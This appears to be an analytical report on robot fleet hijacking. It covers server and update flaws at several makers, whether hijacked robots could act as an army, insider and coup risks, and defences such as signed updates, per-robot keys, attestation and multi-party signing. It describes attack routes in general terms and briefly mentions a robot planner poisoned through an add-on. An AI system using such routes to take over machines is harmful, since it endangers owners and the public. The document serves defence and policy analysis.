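An intruder who can only send commands through a broker loses control when the maker repairs the broker. Software that an intruder installed through the update system would stay on the robots even after the maker repaired its servers.

If the robots accept only signed updates, someone who breaks into the update server can hold back fixes but can't install altered firmware without the signing key. Two of the three robots in the Alias study lacked this protection. The exoskeleton checked updates only with a checksum, which an intruder could recalculate. The window cleaner accepted harmless test data through its update service without checking who had sent it.

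Neither test involved sending altered firmware to a whole fleet. The intruders who broke into the "1001" drone firmware servers in 2025 may have come closest to being able to, but the group that ran the servers reported no tampering.

Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that if an owner changed a Yarbo robot's shared password, the next firmware update changed it back. After Makris's disclosure, Yarbo replaced the shared passwords through automatic updates, which it said would take about 30 minutes to install on each robot. The company was still working on separate credentials for each robot, so that breaking into one would not give an attacker access to the rest.

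Root access through a broker can have the same lasting effect as a malicious update. Before 20 July, an intruder could have used the Shark fault to install hidden software on a vacuum, and SharkNinja's server repair might not have removed it. Nobody has reported finding such software.

### How many robots has anyone actually attacked?

The large numbers in these cases count different things, and none of them is a number of hijacked robots.

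| Robots | Reported reach | What the researchers tested | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | About 7,000 vacuums | Data from thousands of vacuums, and live video from Azdoufal's own | February 2026 |
| Shark | 673,816 vacuums that gave a related reply | Takeover of a vacuum that tokay0 had bought | July 2026 |
| Pudu | Any of the maker's robots, according to BobDaHacker | Requests to Pudu's servers | August 2025 |
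| Yarbo | Roughly 6,000 or more than 11,000 robots | Remote takeover of a mower | Shared passwords replaced in 2026, with further work under way |
| Hookii | 267 mowers | Takeover of one mower, and permission to command the others | None reported in the study |

Olivier (2026), in *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance*, reports 14 flaws in the online services of Mammotion, another maker of robot mowers. Some allowed remote control, and an intruder could have collected data on about 337,000 accounts. That figure counts accounts, not mowers an intruder could have controlled.

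According to The Verge's article on the Romo, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in people's homes in 2024, chased pets with them and used them to shout racist abuse. Nothing in the article indicates that the hackers controlled all of Ecovacs' vacuums at once.

There are also hints of unexplained access. DJI said that nearly all the activity it found on the Romo servers came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". On Hookii's broker, the Alias team found an unidentified outside computer that had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. It may have belonged to an intruder or to someone working for the company.

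An intruder who only watched through the robots' cameras could go unnoticed, as could a worm that only listened. The best evidence of such an intrusion is in the maker's own records, and the maker has a reason to play it down. The lack of any known attack on a whole fleet is therefore stronger evidence that fleets haven't been used for violence than that they haven't been used for spying.

### A server fault compared with a worm

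Distance protects robots in scattered homes from a Bluetooth worm, but not from a fault in a broker. Azdoufal had access from Barcelona to DJI's servers for the United States, China and the European Union.

The attack can also be much faster than a worm. An intruder whose computer could send 1,000 commands a second could send one to each of the 673,816 Shark vacuums in a little over 11 minutes. In the warehouse example, the worm needed 37 minutes to infect half of 40 robots. A command that failed on one vacuum would not stop the commands to the others. Robots that were switched off or offline would escape until they reconnected.

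The maker can close a fault in its servers for every robot at once. SharkNinja did so without installing anything on the vacuums. Unitree's server repair also stopped the demonstrated UniBLEed attack, but UniPwn remains a danger on every Unitree robot whose owner hasn't installed the fix.

In an emergency, the maker could also shut the broker down. A vacuum would lose its app and schedule but could still clean when someone pressed the button. A hospital whose delivery robots take all their orders through the maker's servers would have to have staff carry the medicines until the broker came back.

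An owner can do much less about a fault in the maker's servers than about one in the robot itself. Someone worried about UniPwn can install new firmware, but a Shark owner who read about tokay0's discovery on 13 July could only disconnect the vacuum from Wi-Fi and wait for SharkNinja to fix the fault.

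## Would many hijacked robots amount to an army?

An intruder who could command 673,816 robot vacuums could film many homes but could not use the vacuums to seize or hold a building, because most of them can't open a door or climb stairs.

To act as an army, hijacked robots would need bodies that can do the work, and weapons or at least a useful load. They would also need energy, communications that the other side can't easily cut, a plan that coordinates them, and people to repair them and fetch the ones that get stuck. An army arranges these things in advance, but a hijacker has to make do with whatever the owners have. All of this takes time, and the owners or the maker may switch the robots off first.

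### How many humanoids are there?

Humanoids are the most likely candidates for a robot force because their makers design them for places built for people. Research firms disagree about how many there are. For 2025, Omdia counted roughly 13,000 (Ngo, 2026), while IDC counted around 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). The figures for 2026 from TechNode (2026) and Counterpoint Research (2026) are closer together.

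| Period | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13,000 (Ngo) | 18,000 (CGTN) |
| January to June 2026 | 19,100 (TechNode) | More than 22,000 (Counterpoint Research) |
| All of 2026, forecast | More than 50,000 (Counterpoint Research) | 60,000 (TechNode) |

According to heise's report from the Hamburg hacker congress, Qu's team put sales of a single model, the Unitree G1, at more than 50,000. That figure looks far too high. IDC's count of humanoids shipped in 2025 was 508% higher than the year before, which implies about 3,000 in 2024 and about 21,000 from all makers over the two years. Unitree itself claimed more than 5,500 humanoids of all models for 2025, so a G1 worm would have fewer targets than heise's report suggested.

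Counterpoint Research estimates that Unitree shipped more than 7,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. A hijacker would need to take over about 8% of all the humanoids the company had shipped since the start of 2025 to control 1,000.

Many of these robots are small. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, of which only 1,300 were full-size. Their locations are also poorly suited to a fighting force. Counterpoint Research estimates that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 went into entertainment, research and the production of training data, compared with 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses. By TechNode's figures, industrial and commercial uses account for more than 70%. The two may be classifying the same machines differently, since renting out dancing robots could count as either entertainment or commercial use.

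### A thousand robots for one hour

Suppose an attacker takes over 1,000 humanoids with two-hour batteries and finds them half charged on average. The energy available is

1,000 robots × 2 hours × 0.5 = 1,000 robot-hours

Once their batteries run out, the robots need people or docks to recharge them. If the charge levels of 1,000 robots ranged evenly from empty to full, 500 would still be moving after one hour and none after two. The attacker could instead use them in relays and keep about 42 active for a whole day, if the others used no power while they waited.

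According to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, Ukrainian officers say that one remote-controlled ground robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days. That is 1,080 hours, slightly more than the 1,000 humanoids could manage between them. The robot could do it because soldiers serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours, and it probably spent much of the time standing still.

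The two-hour battery life is an assumption, and the total robot-hours are proportional to it. A one-hour battery would give 500 robot-hours and a four-hour battery 2,000. Even if the assumption were badly wrong, the robots could cause a disturbance for an afternoon but not occupy a place for long.

A maker's own figure may not be a reliable guide to endurance either, because so much depends on the work. In Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*, soldiers of Ukraine's 33rd Mechanized Brigade describe a tracked supply robot whose manual lists a range of 20 kilometres on a charge. In deep mud and snow, it could make a delivery trip only one way, and then they might wait six to eight hours for it to charge. A humanoid in a warehouse works on a flat floor, but it uses power to keep its balance.

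The G1's small payload is another difficulty. The Termit, a Ukrainian tracked robot, can carry up to 300 kilograms. A G1 weighs only a fraction of that, so it could not carry nearly as much. It also comes without a weapon, so an attacker on another continent would need someone nearby to supply one or would have to rely on objects the robot could find and pick up.

### What changes when the robots are scattered

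If all 1,000 robots were in one warehouse, they could block its exits for an hour or overwhelm the people inside. But a maker sells to many customers, so an attacker who exploited a fault in its servers might get 25 robots in each of 40 countries. Robots in different towns could not join up, because a half-charged robot walking at 3.6 kilometres an hour would stop after an hour, even if every door and road were open to it.

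Scattered robots are more useful for surveillance and disruption than as an army. The attacker would have cameras and microphones inside hundreds of organisations and could cause small incidents in 40 countries on the same morning. The police in each country would see only a few malfunctioning machines and might take days to connect them with the incidents elsewhere.

### How many people does a ground robot need?

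The war in Ukraine is the best available test of what robots need to be useful as a force. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Ukrainian ground robots carried out 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. Most were supply runs, but the robots also evacuate wounded soldiers, lay and clear mines, and sometimes fire on Russian positions.

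These robots haven't removed the need for soldiers. In the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers* (2025), Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka says that commanding one takes a crew and that "So far, we haven't reduced personnel, we've reduced risk." RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) also says that remote-controlled robots do not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, although the operator survives if the robot is destroyed.

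A robot depends on more people and machines than its own crew. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine who specialised in bomb disposal, writes for the Modern War Institute that Ukrainian brigades put workshops of ten to twelve people in their drone and robot battalions. The workshops repair machines within hours, make spare parts and change radio frequencies when the Russians jam them. Kyiv Post describes evacuation robots that set out only after a flying drone has checked the route, often with armed drones covering them. When a robot runs out of power or gets stuck in mud, the soldiers in Frontliner's report may have to walk several kilometres to recover it while enemy drones hunt them.

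None of these accounts gives a number of people per robot, so they can't show exactly how many helpers a hijacker would need. Controlling the 1,000 humanoids would take 1,000 people if each robot needed its own operator, or 200 if one person could handle five, not counting anyone needed to charge or repair the robots.

Training might be a smaller obstacle. Frontliner interviewed a 54-year-old operator who had a few days of instruction before he began driving a robot, and his commander considers the work relatively simple. Small Wars Journal calls it harder than it looks. Rivero's experience supports that view. In Afghanistan in 2013, he spent nearly forty minutes moving a robot down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb because none of the robot's four cameras showed what was under its tracks.

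Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that Ukrainian companies are automating parts of the work of operating drones and ground robots so that one person can run several. This might help a hijacker too, if the robots' own planning software can carry out a short request. But RAND found in April 2026 that most autonomy in ground robots still covered specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions, and that operators still did most of the driving.

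### Robots that attack

Ukraine has used robots to attack without infantry beside them. In April 2026, ground robots and drones captured a Russian position. A RAND article calls the capture a milestone but predicts that robots will do more supporting than fighting for the foreseeable future, because wheels and tracks can't cross much of the ground that soldiers can.

A larger attempt may have failed. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) relays Russian claims that 28 Ukrainian robots attacked near the town of Lyman in late October. Twenty reportedly carried grenade launchers and eight carried explosives. The Russian sources say reconnaissance spotted the robots and that drones repelled the attack. Ukraine had not confirmed the event by 6 November, so both the number of robots and the result are uncertain.

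Ordinary losses are heavy as well. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports a Ukrainian claim that works out to about 12 robots hit a day. The Ukrainian General Staff's separate count is only 3,213 since 2022, so the claim may be too high or may include robots that survived. Either way, an army at war has to keep replacing its robots. Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before. A hijacker has no factory and would have to replace losses by hijacking more robots, after the first attack had warned all their owners.

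Even military robots need work before they are ready. In Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, a liaison officer says that units have to modify basically every model they receive. Soldiers add cameras and satellite terminals, and they complained that driving one foreign machine triggered its safety cut-off. Buying a small robot force would probably be easier than hijacking one. Small Wars Journal puts the price of an armed Ukrainian ground robot at $10,000 to $30,000, so 1,000 would cost $10 million to $30 million. A state could afford that and would get machines designed for the job.

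### How long before someone switches them off?

A hijacker usually depends on the victim's equipment. Commands reach the robots through the owner's Wi-Fi, a mobile network or the maker's servers, and whoever runs these can cut the connection. Ukrainian units switch between satellite links, radio, relay drones and fibre-optic cable when one fails, and still lose contact. The robots also depend on the owner for power. Russian pilots kept charging and repairing their drones after installing "1001" because they had wanted the change, but the owner of a hijacked humanoid would want to stop the robot.

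*Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), a report from Recorded Future, a company that sells information about security threats, describes a hypothetical attack on a munitions factory that has bought 100 humanoid robots. Attackers within Bluetooth range order one robot into a restricted area, and the command spreads to every robot within ten metres. Workers raise the alarm. Security experts find that the robots have been sending camera and microphone data abroad since they arrived, giving state-sponsored spies the factory's production methods and munitions designs. The company pulls all 100 robots off the floor, and production stops for weeks. Regulators fine the company for poor security, and a government customer cancels its contracts because of the breach. Nobody in the scenario is hurt, and the robots never act as a force.

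A short attack could still succeed. Robots that attacked the people around them for ten minutes would not need a repair workshop or a second battery, and the victims might not reach an off switch in time. Surprise helps less with anything that takes hours, such as occupying a government building, because the defenders can wait for the batteries to run down.

### What hijackers have actually done

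In the best-known hijackings of home robots, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in the United States in 2024 and used them to chase pets and shout abuse. Unlike the laboratory takeovers, these were attacks on strangers.

The intruders used the vacuums to frighten and humiliate people, which shows that even a weak robot can make a family feel unsafe at home. The published accounts do not describe vacuums working together, and a vacuum cleaner has little ability to injure anyone. Recorded Future calls the case an early indicator of what may follow, but the case gives no reason to think that the intruders could have done much more with these machines.

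### Uses that don't need an army

A few weak machines are enough for several crimes. Recorded Future rates disruption, the theft of trade secrets and financial fraud as high risks for companies that buy insecure robots. Fraud does not require the robot to move, because the attacker uses it to get into the company's network and reaches the payment systems from there.

| Use | What the attacker needs | Closest evidence |
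|---|---|---|
| Spying | A camera or microphone in the right room | Azdoufal's access to data from thousands of Romo vacuums |
| Disruption | Enough doubt about the robots to make the owner withdraw them | Recorded Future's imagined factory |
| Extortion | Software that disables robots the owner relies on | IOActive's proof-of-concept ransomware for NAO and Pepper |
| Isolated injury | One strong or sharp machine close to a person | The researchers' remote takeover of a Yarbo mower, with no reported injury |

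Hijacking more robots helps with the first three, because each one gives the attacker another room to watch or another customer to threaten. The robots don't need to meet, and for spying they can stay on their charging docks, so the limits on energy and distance that rule out an army hardly matter here.

Whether anyone is injured depends more on the kind of robot than on how many there are. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the compilers of the robot-flaw database launched in December 2026 thought 81 of its 255 robot entries could seriously affect physical safety. The figure is their own judgement of what might happen, and they stress that it does not count proven attacks.

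### A robot dog that armed forces already use

Household robots lack most of what a force needs, but military robots already have some of it. Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics. The US Air Force took one on a simulated mission in 2023.

In July 2026 Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, published three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of the app that controls the Vision 60 robot. According to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), the first flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. The second let an outsider secretly join a session while the real operator was still in control. The third let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

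The advisory lists no fix and no known attacks using the flaws. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory published nine months earlier, also warned that an attacker could take full control of the robot, but through different flaws. It listed no fix either.

An attacker has to be on the right network to exploit the 2026 flaws, and getting onto it may be difficult on a guarded base. The advisories also don't establish whether military customers use the same app and settings as other buyers, or whether any affected robot carries a weapon. They confirm that outsiders could take over this model, but they are not evidence that anyone could capture an army's robots.

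An enemy might gain more by stopping the robots than by steering them. Suppose a base relies on ten robot dogs to patrol its fence. An intruder who wanted to use them as attackers would need a plan, a weapon for each robot and a way to keep the soldiers from disabling them. It would be enough to halt the patrols for a few minutes if the aim were to let in a human raiding party. Davidson made a similar point about coups, where robots can help the plotters by doing nothing.

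### Musk's "robot army"

A person with lawful authority over robots can skip most of the hijacker's work. On a call with Tesla's investors in October 2025, Elon Musk asked whether he would have influence over the "robot army" of Optimus humanoids that the company might build. Futurism quotes him as wanting "not control, but a strong influence". According to The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla's self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty*, he said he would not feel comfortable building it without that influence.

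Musk was arguing for more voting power at Tesla. Shareholders were about to vote on a pay package that could make him the first trillionaire, with targets that included a million Optimus robots. Futurism reports that he held about 13% of the company and wanted 25%, while The Nightly reports that he wanted at least 20%. He may have used "army" loosely to mean a large number of working machines, and nothing in the quoted remarks concerns weapons or fighting.

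A million robots would be more than 20 times the number of humanoids that all makers shipped from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026, even on the higher counts. At that scale, influence over Tesla could matter a great deal if the company could still command or update robots after selling them. But owning a quarter of the shares would not by itself entitle Musk to operate a customer's robot. If he ordered Tesla's staff to turn robots against their owners, he would be acting as a powerful insider, and the order would be unlawful almost everywhere.

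A military commander is in a stronger position, because the robots belong to the state the commander serves. The table compares the three, using inferences from what each person controls.

| Requirement | Hijacker | Head of the robots' maker | Military commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A flaw or stolen credentials | The company's staff and servers | Comes with the office |
| Bodies and weapons | Whatever the owners bought | Chooses the bodies, but sells them for civilian work | The state buys both for fighting |
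| Power and repair | Lost when the owners object | Has technicians, but the owners control the sockets | Troops and workshops |
| Communications | Networks that other people can cut | The maker's servers, through the owners' networks | The army's own links, which an enemy may jam |
| Time | Until an owner or the maker notices | Until owners or the authorities notice | No need to hide |
| People who could refuse | Accomplices | Employees | Operators, technicians and other officers |

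Once the robots are in service, the commander needs the fewest steps, because he or she only has to give an order that the robots and their crews will follow. A hijacker has to break in, keep control, reach more robots and direct them, and then find weapons, power and people. This supports the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people already in charge are the greater danger, at least when it comes to seizing a country. A state needs years and a great deal of money to build the force, but it can do so openly.

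There is very little direct evidence about how much control the maker has over its robots. In his quoted remarks, Musk doesn't say whether Tesla could send movement commands to every Optimus at once, how many employees would have to approve them, or whether an owner could refuse an update. Someone would have to examine the company's servers and the robot itself to find out, because sales figures don't include this information.

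The most useful figure for military commanders would be the number of people each armed robot needs, measured in the same units every year. Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade intends to replace roughly 30% of its infantry with ground robots, according to TechRadar, but its robots still have operators. A Ukrainian officer who gave an illegal order today would need those operators to carry it out. If one person could run 50 armed robots instead of one, the officer would need to persuade far fewer people.

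## Which defences keep the limits in place, and who then holds the keys?

A well-protected robot accepts commands and new software only from people with the right cryptographic keys, which are secret numbers used to approve the software or prove the right to give a command. A hijacker and a military commander both need robots that accept their orders, so keys that keep out the hijacker also add to the power of whoever holds them.

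### Where the known flaws are

The Robotic Hacking Community runs the database of robot flaws that launched in December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 65.5% of the database's 255 robot records describe attacks that can be made over a network without a login, and that 49.8% have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software.

A high share of the attacks need no login, which suggests that makers could prevent many takeovers by checking who is giving a command. The share without a confirmed fix is harder to interpret, because a maker may repair a flaw without announcing it. But slow repair is an old problem in this industry. *Robot Cybersecurity, a review* found that makers took several years on average to deal with a flaw, and that some passed the problem on to their customers.

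Only eight of the 1,134 records that the group assessed describe attacks that require someone to touch the hardware. The low count doesn't show that robots can resist an owner who opens them up. Researchers probably publish more remote flaws because those endanger more people, and many would not count opening your own robot as an attack.

The security company VicOne helped build the database. VicOne's researchers also organised the group's robot-hacking event, according to CTFtime, a website that lists hacking contests. VicOne sells security testing to robot makers, so it benefits if they worry about the results.

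### Secure start-up and signed updates

Secure start-up prevents a robot from running software that its maker has not approved. When the robot starts, a small program built permanently into its chip checks the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the software that moves the robot. If a check fails, the robot does not start or loads a clean copy.

The checks use a pair of keys. The maker signs its software with a private key that it keeps to itself. Every robot contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one, so someone who takes a robot apart finds nothing that would let them sign software for the others. The Philips lamps of 2016 lacked this protection because each lamp contained the same secret that Philips used for its updates.

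Updates have to pass the same check. The robot should also refuse any version older than the one it has. Otherwise, an intruder could install a genuine old version and exploit a flaw that the maker has since repaired. Kevin Finisterre complained that DJI used this kind of block to stop its customers from returning to older software.

Secure start-up works against takeovers meant to last, such as altered firmware or a worm that survives a restart, but it doesn't close the flaw that let the intruder in. Someone who used UniPwn to take over a Unitree robot would lose control when the robot restarted, but could return a minute later through the same Bluetooth flaw.

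Settings are harder to protect than programs because installers must be able to change them. If the robot checks its programs but not its settings files, an intruder can raise the limit and the robot will still start normally.

Limited evidence suggests that attackers find this layer difficult. The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026) describes a contest at DEF CON that August, in which 16 teams tried to change the behaviour of robots. Between them, the teams solved every core challenge except one, which involved cryptography and firmware. But the conference lasted four days, while an owner can spend a year working on one robot.

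### A separate key for every robot

Suppose extracting a key from a robot takes two days of skilled work. If 10,000 robots share the key, those two days are enough to get into all of them. If each robot has its own, the same attacker needs 20,000 days, or about 55 years.

The safest way to create separate keys is for each robot to generate its own pair inside a secure chip at the factory. The private key never leaves the chip and the maker records only the public one, so the maker has no list of private keys that could leak. The robot later identifies itself by signing a random number that the server has just sent. The number is new each time, so an attacker can't impersonate the robot by replaying an earlier exchange.

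With UniPwn and with the Yarbo and Hookii mowers, one extracted secret worked on every robot. Giving each robot its own key would have prevented this. Separate keys don't help if the maker's server gives them to strangers, which is how UniBLEed got around Unitree's. They also don't help if each key grants too much access. The Shark vacuums had separate certificates, but one vacuum's certificate could be used to command the rest.

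### A permission check on every command

A server should check who sent a command, whether that person may use the robot, and whether they may give that particular order. A nurse's account, for example, might be able to call a delivery robot but not change its map. The server should also reject copies of old commands. Checks like these would have stopped the takeovers that the faults in DJI's, Pudu's and Shark's servers made possible.

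Robot developers were slow to adopt such checks. ROS, the predecessor of ROS 2 and the dominant software framework in research robotics, required no login, and the roboticist Stefanie Tellex said its designers "explicitly left security to the end users" (Brown University, 2018).

If the server does all the checking, anyone who takes it over can still command the fleet. Each robot can avoid this by checking for itself that a command carries a signature from the owner's phone. The server then only delivers commands, and neither it nor the maker's engineers can forge them. The engineers would therefore need the owner's approval to diagnose a fault remotely.

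A server can also cap the number of robots one account may command. A family with two vacuums has no reason to send orders to 600,000, and the cap would still work if someone set the permissions wrongly.

None of this helps when an intruder uses a stolen account or the rightful user gives a harmful order. RoboGuard and the safety filters are designed for those cases.

### A safety controller that the main computer cannot rewrite

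To keep a hijacked computer from raising its limits, a safety controller should follow a simple rule:

permitted speed = the lower of the requested speed and the installer's limit

The main computer can request a lower limit when a person comes near, but to raise the limit, someone must turn a key in the cabinet or connect a special device by cable. This requirement would have stopped the attack that Lucas Apa demonstrated in 2017, in which he replaced the file containing the arm's safety settings.

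The controller also needs its own protection. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020) records a flaw in the use of a safety controller from the German company SICK. The controller still had its default credentials, so an intruder could disable safety features even though it was separate hardware.

Even a well-protected controller can't stop a hijacked hospital robot from taking medicine to the wrong ward or filming the patients on the way.

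### Remote proof that the software is unaltered

Engineers call this remote attestation. As the robot starts, each program calculates a fingerprint of the next one, a short number that changes if anything in the program changes. It sends the fingerprint to a secure chip, which combines it with the record it already holds:

new record = H(old record, fingerprint)

H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. A malicious program that starts later can add to the record, but it can't find an addition that would make the record match an unaltered robot's.

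The maker's server then sends the robot a random number. The chip signs the number together with its record, and the server compares the record with those of approved software. If they don't match, the server can stop relaying the robot's messages and warn the robot's owner. This would expose a hidden change to the software, and it could slow a worm if robots required the same proof from one another before accepting a connection.

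Attestation relies on a record of the software that the robot started with, so an intruder who alters a running program in memory can go unnoticed until the next restart. It also can't detect harmful software that the supplier has approved. For example, the planner that made a robot arm stab a toy hand would have passed if its poisoned add-on had been on the approved list.

### Updates that need several signatures

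A signed update is only as trustworthy as the people who can sign it. To guard against a dishonest employee, a robot can store the public keys of several groups and install an update only when enough of them have signed it. The signers might be the maker's software team, its safety department, an independent laboratory and a large customer.

If there are n signers and an attacker has a chance q of getting any one key, the chance of getting at least the k keys needed is

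P = Σ C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i signers out of n. The table assumes that q is 5%, and that each signer has a 10% chance of being unavailable when an urgent repair is ready. Both figures are illustrative.

| Signatures needed | Chance that an attacker gets enough keys | Chance that an urgent repair has to wait |
|---|---|---|
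| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three signatures out of five makes both a malicious update and a blocked repair less likely than relying on one signer does. Requiring all five makes a malicious update extremely unlikely, but one unavailable signer can then block a repair.

The calculation assumes that the keys are independent. Five keys in one company's safe are little better than one, and five companies in the same country may all have to obey the same government. The signers also have to examine what they sign. Each can build the update from the source code and confirm that it matches the one they are asked to sign, which shows that nobody tampered with the build. They would still have to read the source code to find any harmful changes there.

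### A stop that needs no software

The simplest physical stop is a button that disconnects the motors from their power supply. It works against any takeover if someone is close enough to press it and the robot is safe without power.

The emergency stop also has to keep the robot from restarting. IOActive (2026) describes a woman who died at the Ajin USA plant in Alabama when an industrial robot restarted. According to Andreas Makris, a hacker could cancel the emergency stop on Yarbo's mowers with a command. In a safer design, the robot stays off until someone resets it by hand at the machine.

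Humanoids fall over when they lose power, so engineers can delay the power cut. The safety controller commands the robot to kneel, waits two seconds and then disconnects the motors whether or not it has knelt. An intruder on the main computer could make the robot fall but couldn't keep it moving.

### An owner with tools and an insider with the signing key

Most of these defences are designed to stop an outsider. The table shows how well they work against two people with much better access. The insider is assumed to have the maker's signing key but no accomplices.

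| Defence | Owner with tools and time | Insider with the signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Secure start-up and signed updates | Can replace the main computer, or try to disrupt the chip during its check | Can sign harmful software that every robot accepts |
| Separate keys | Can use this robot's key but gains nothing against others | Can't copy keys that never leave the chips, but can sign software that misuses them |
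| Permission checks | Already has permission | Can sign an update that removes the checks on the robot |
| Safety controller | Can rewire or replace it | Can't change it if its software is fixed or needs a different key |
| Remote proof | Can disconnect the robot and use it offline | Can defeat it if the server approves whatever the maker has signed |
| Several signatures | Can get around them by replacing the computer | Needs other signers to help or to sign carelessly |
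| Physical stop | Can bypass the switch | Can't change it |

No defence in the table reliably stops an owner willing to take the robot apart, because that person can connect the motors to a different computer. A maker can still prevent one owner's discovery from being turned into a download that works on every robot.

The Russian drone modifications show how much this might matter. The volunteers claimed to modify about 500 drones a day by installing software from a laptop. If each drone had needed four hours of work with a soldering iron, 500 a day would have required 250 technicians working eight-hour shifts. An army at war could find that many, but a hobbyist who wanted to fly a little higher probably wouldn't spend four hours soldering.

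Against an insider, requiring several signatures is the best protection, along with a safety controller that the ordinary update system can't touch.

### Who should hold the keys?

A lock that keeps intruders out of a robot can also stop owners from repairing it and researchers from studying it. Makris, Mayoral-Vilches and tokay0 studied robots that they or their colleagues could get into, and makers fixed several of the flaws they reported. If every robot were perfectly sealed, almost no one outside the maker's staff could look for such flaws.

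The main argument for leaving the keys with the maker is that it can repair flaws quickly, as SharkNinja did on its servers. When owners have to install the repair themselves, many don't. Universal Robots fixed a flaw in 2026, but TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* warns that the patch "does nothing until someone actually installs it".

The maker may also go out of business before the robot wears out. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) describes a study in which the security company Forescout examined the networking software in industrial equipment, medical devices and other connected products. The researchers used AI models and existing tools to find 99 flaws, 66 of them previously unknown. Some affected products no longer had a vendor to repair them.

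The models cost at most about $2,300 to run, and the work took 90 hours, most of it spent confirming the results. In an earlier project, the researchers spent about nine months analysing code manually, but the 90 hours don't include the time they needed to build the new system. The system found only 33 of 82 known flaws. Still, at that price an attacker could afford to examine a robot whose maker has closed. If the robot accepts only software signed by that maker, nobody can legitimately fix the flaws the attacker finds.

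If a maker published its old signing key, owners could repair their robots, but criminals could also sign software for all of them. A better final update would let each owner add their own key. A maker could offer this from the start, with a switch inside the casing that a person must hold down while adding the key, which a remote attacker can't do. The robot could show a warning whenever it starts with software that the maker hasn't signed, so that second-hand buyers would know.

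This suits a vacuum cleaner, but not a drone that can reach an airport, because the owner could use the new key to delete the geofence. For such a drone, it makes more sense to split the keys. The owner could approve changes to the camera or battery settings, while the aviation authority signed any permission to enter a restricted zone. Each permission could be limited to one drone, one place and one day. CopterSafe's founder could then have made his permitted flights without a modification that removed the limits around every airport.

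| Who holds the keys | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Can repair the whole fleet quickly | One company, insider or government order can change every robot |
| Owner | Can repair a robot that the maker has abandoned | Can remove limits that protect other people, or fail to install repairs |
| Several parties | No single holder can change the most important limits | Slower, and somebody has to pay the signers |

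Splitting the keys is most useful for armed robots, where the danger Davidson describes comes from one office having sole command. If a change to the robots' chain of command needed signatures from parliament and the courts as well as the army, a head of state could not make it alone. But this protection depends on those institutions being independent, because a leader who had already filled them with loyal people would get all the signatures.

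### An off-switch for the whole fleet

A maker that discovers a hijacking may want to stop every robot at once. The stop works only if the message reaches a separate safety controller, not just the hijacked main computer.

Whoever can send that message has power over the fleet, even if the message can only stop robots. A criminal who stole the key could demand a ransom from every hospital that uses the maker's delivery robots. An enemy could halt the robot dogs that guard a base, and coup plotters could stop robots that would otherwise defend the government.

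An intruder might also block the stop message. To guard against this, the maker could give each robot a permission that expires after 24 hours unless renewed. Hijacked robots would then stop within a day even if no message got through, as long as the timer was in the safety controller. But a server failure at the maker lasting more than a day would stop every healthy robot too. A hospital would reasonably refuse such a robot, although a company renting out humanoids for events might accept it.

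The risk is smaller if the stop switch has its own key, which can't be used to steer robots or install software, and if each stop message covers only one site. Stopping more than, say, 1,000 robots could require approval from two people. A local stop button should always work without a key, because a nurse next to a misdirected robot can't wait for a signature.

### What the law requires of makers

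The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), deals most directly with built-in limits. Its safety requirements include a section called "Protection against corruption". The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Some summaries still give 14 January, but IBF Solutions, a machinery compliance company, lists the official correction.

*UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that makers must identify the software and data that a machine needs for compliance and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. Interference, including a cyberattack, must not create a hazardous situation. The regulation lets makers choose the method, so it doesn't specifically require secure start-up or separate keys.

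EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that, under an amendment, the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines have not come directly from the EU's AI Act since 27 July 2026. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them into the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves workers without binding AI-specific protection in the meantime, and gives the example of a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a person.

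The criticism is fair for systems that recognise people, but other requirements partly fill the gap. EUROGIP points out that the general health and safety requirements still apply, and Gowling WLG notes that an outside body will have to assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. The amendment also keeps the duty to protect software against corruption.

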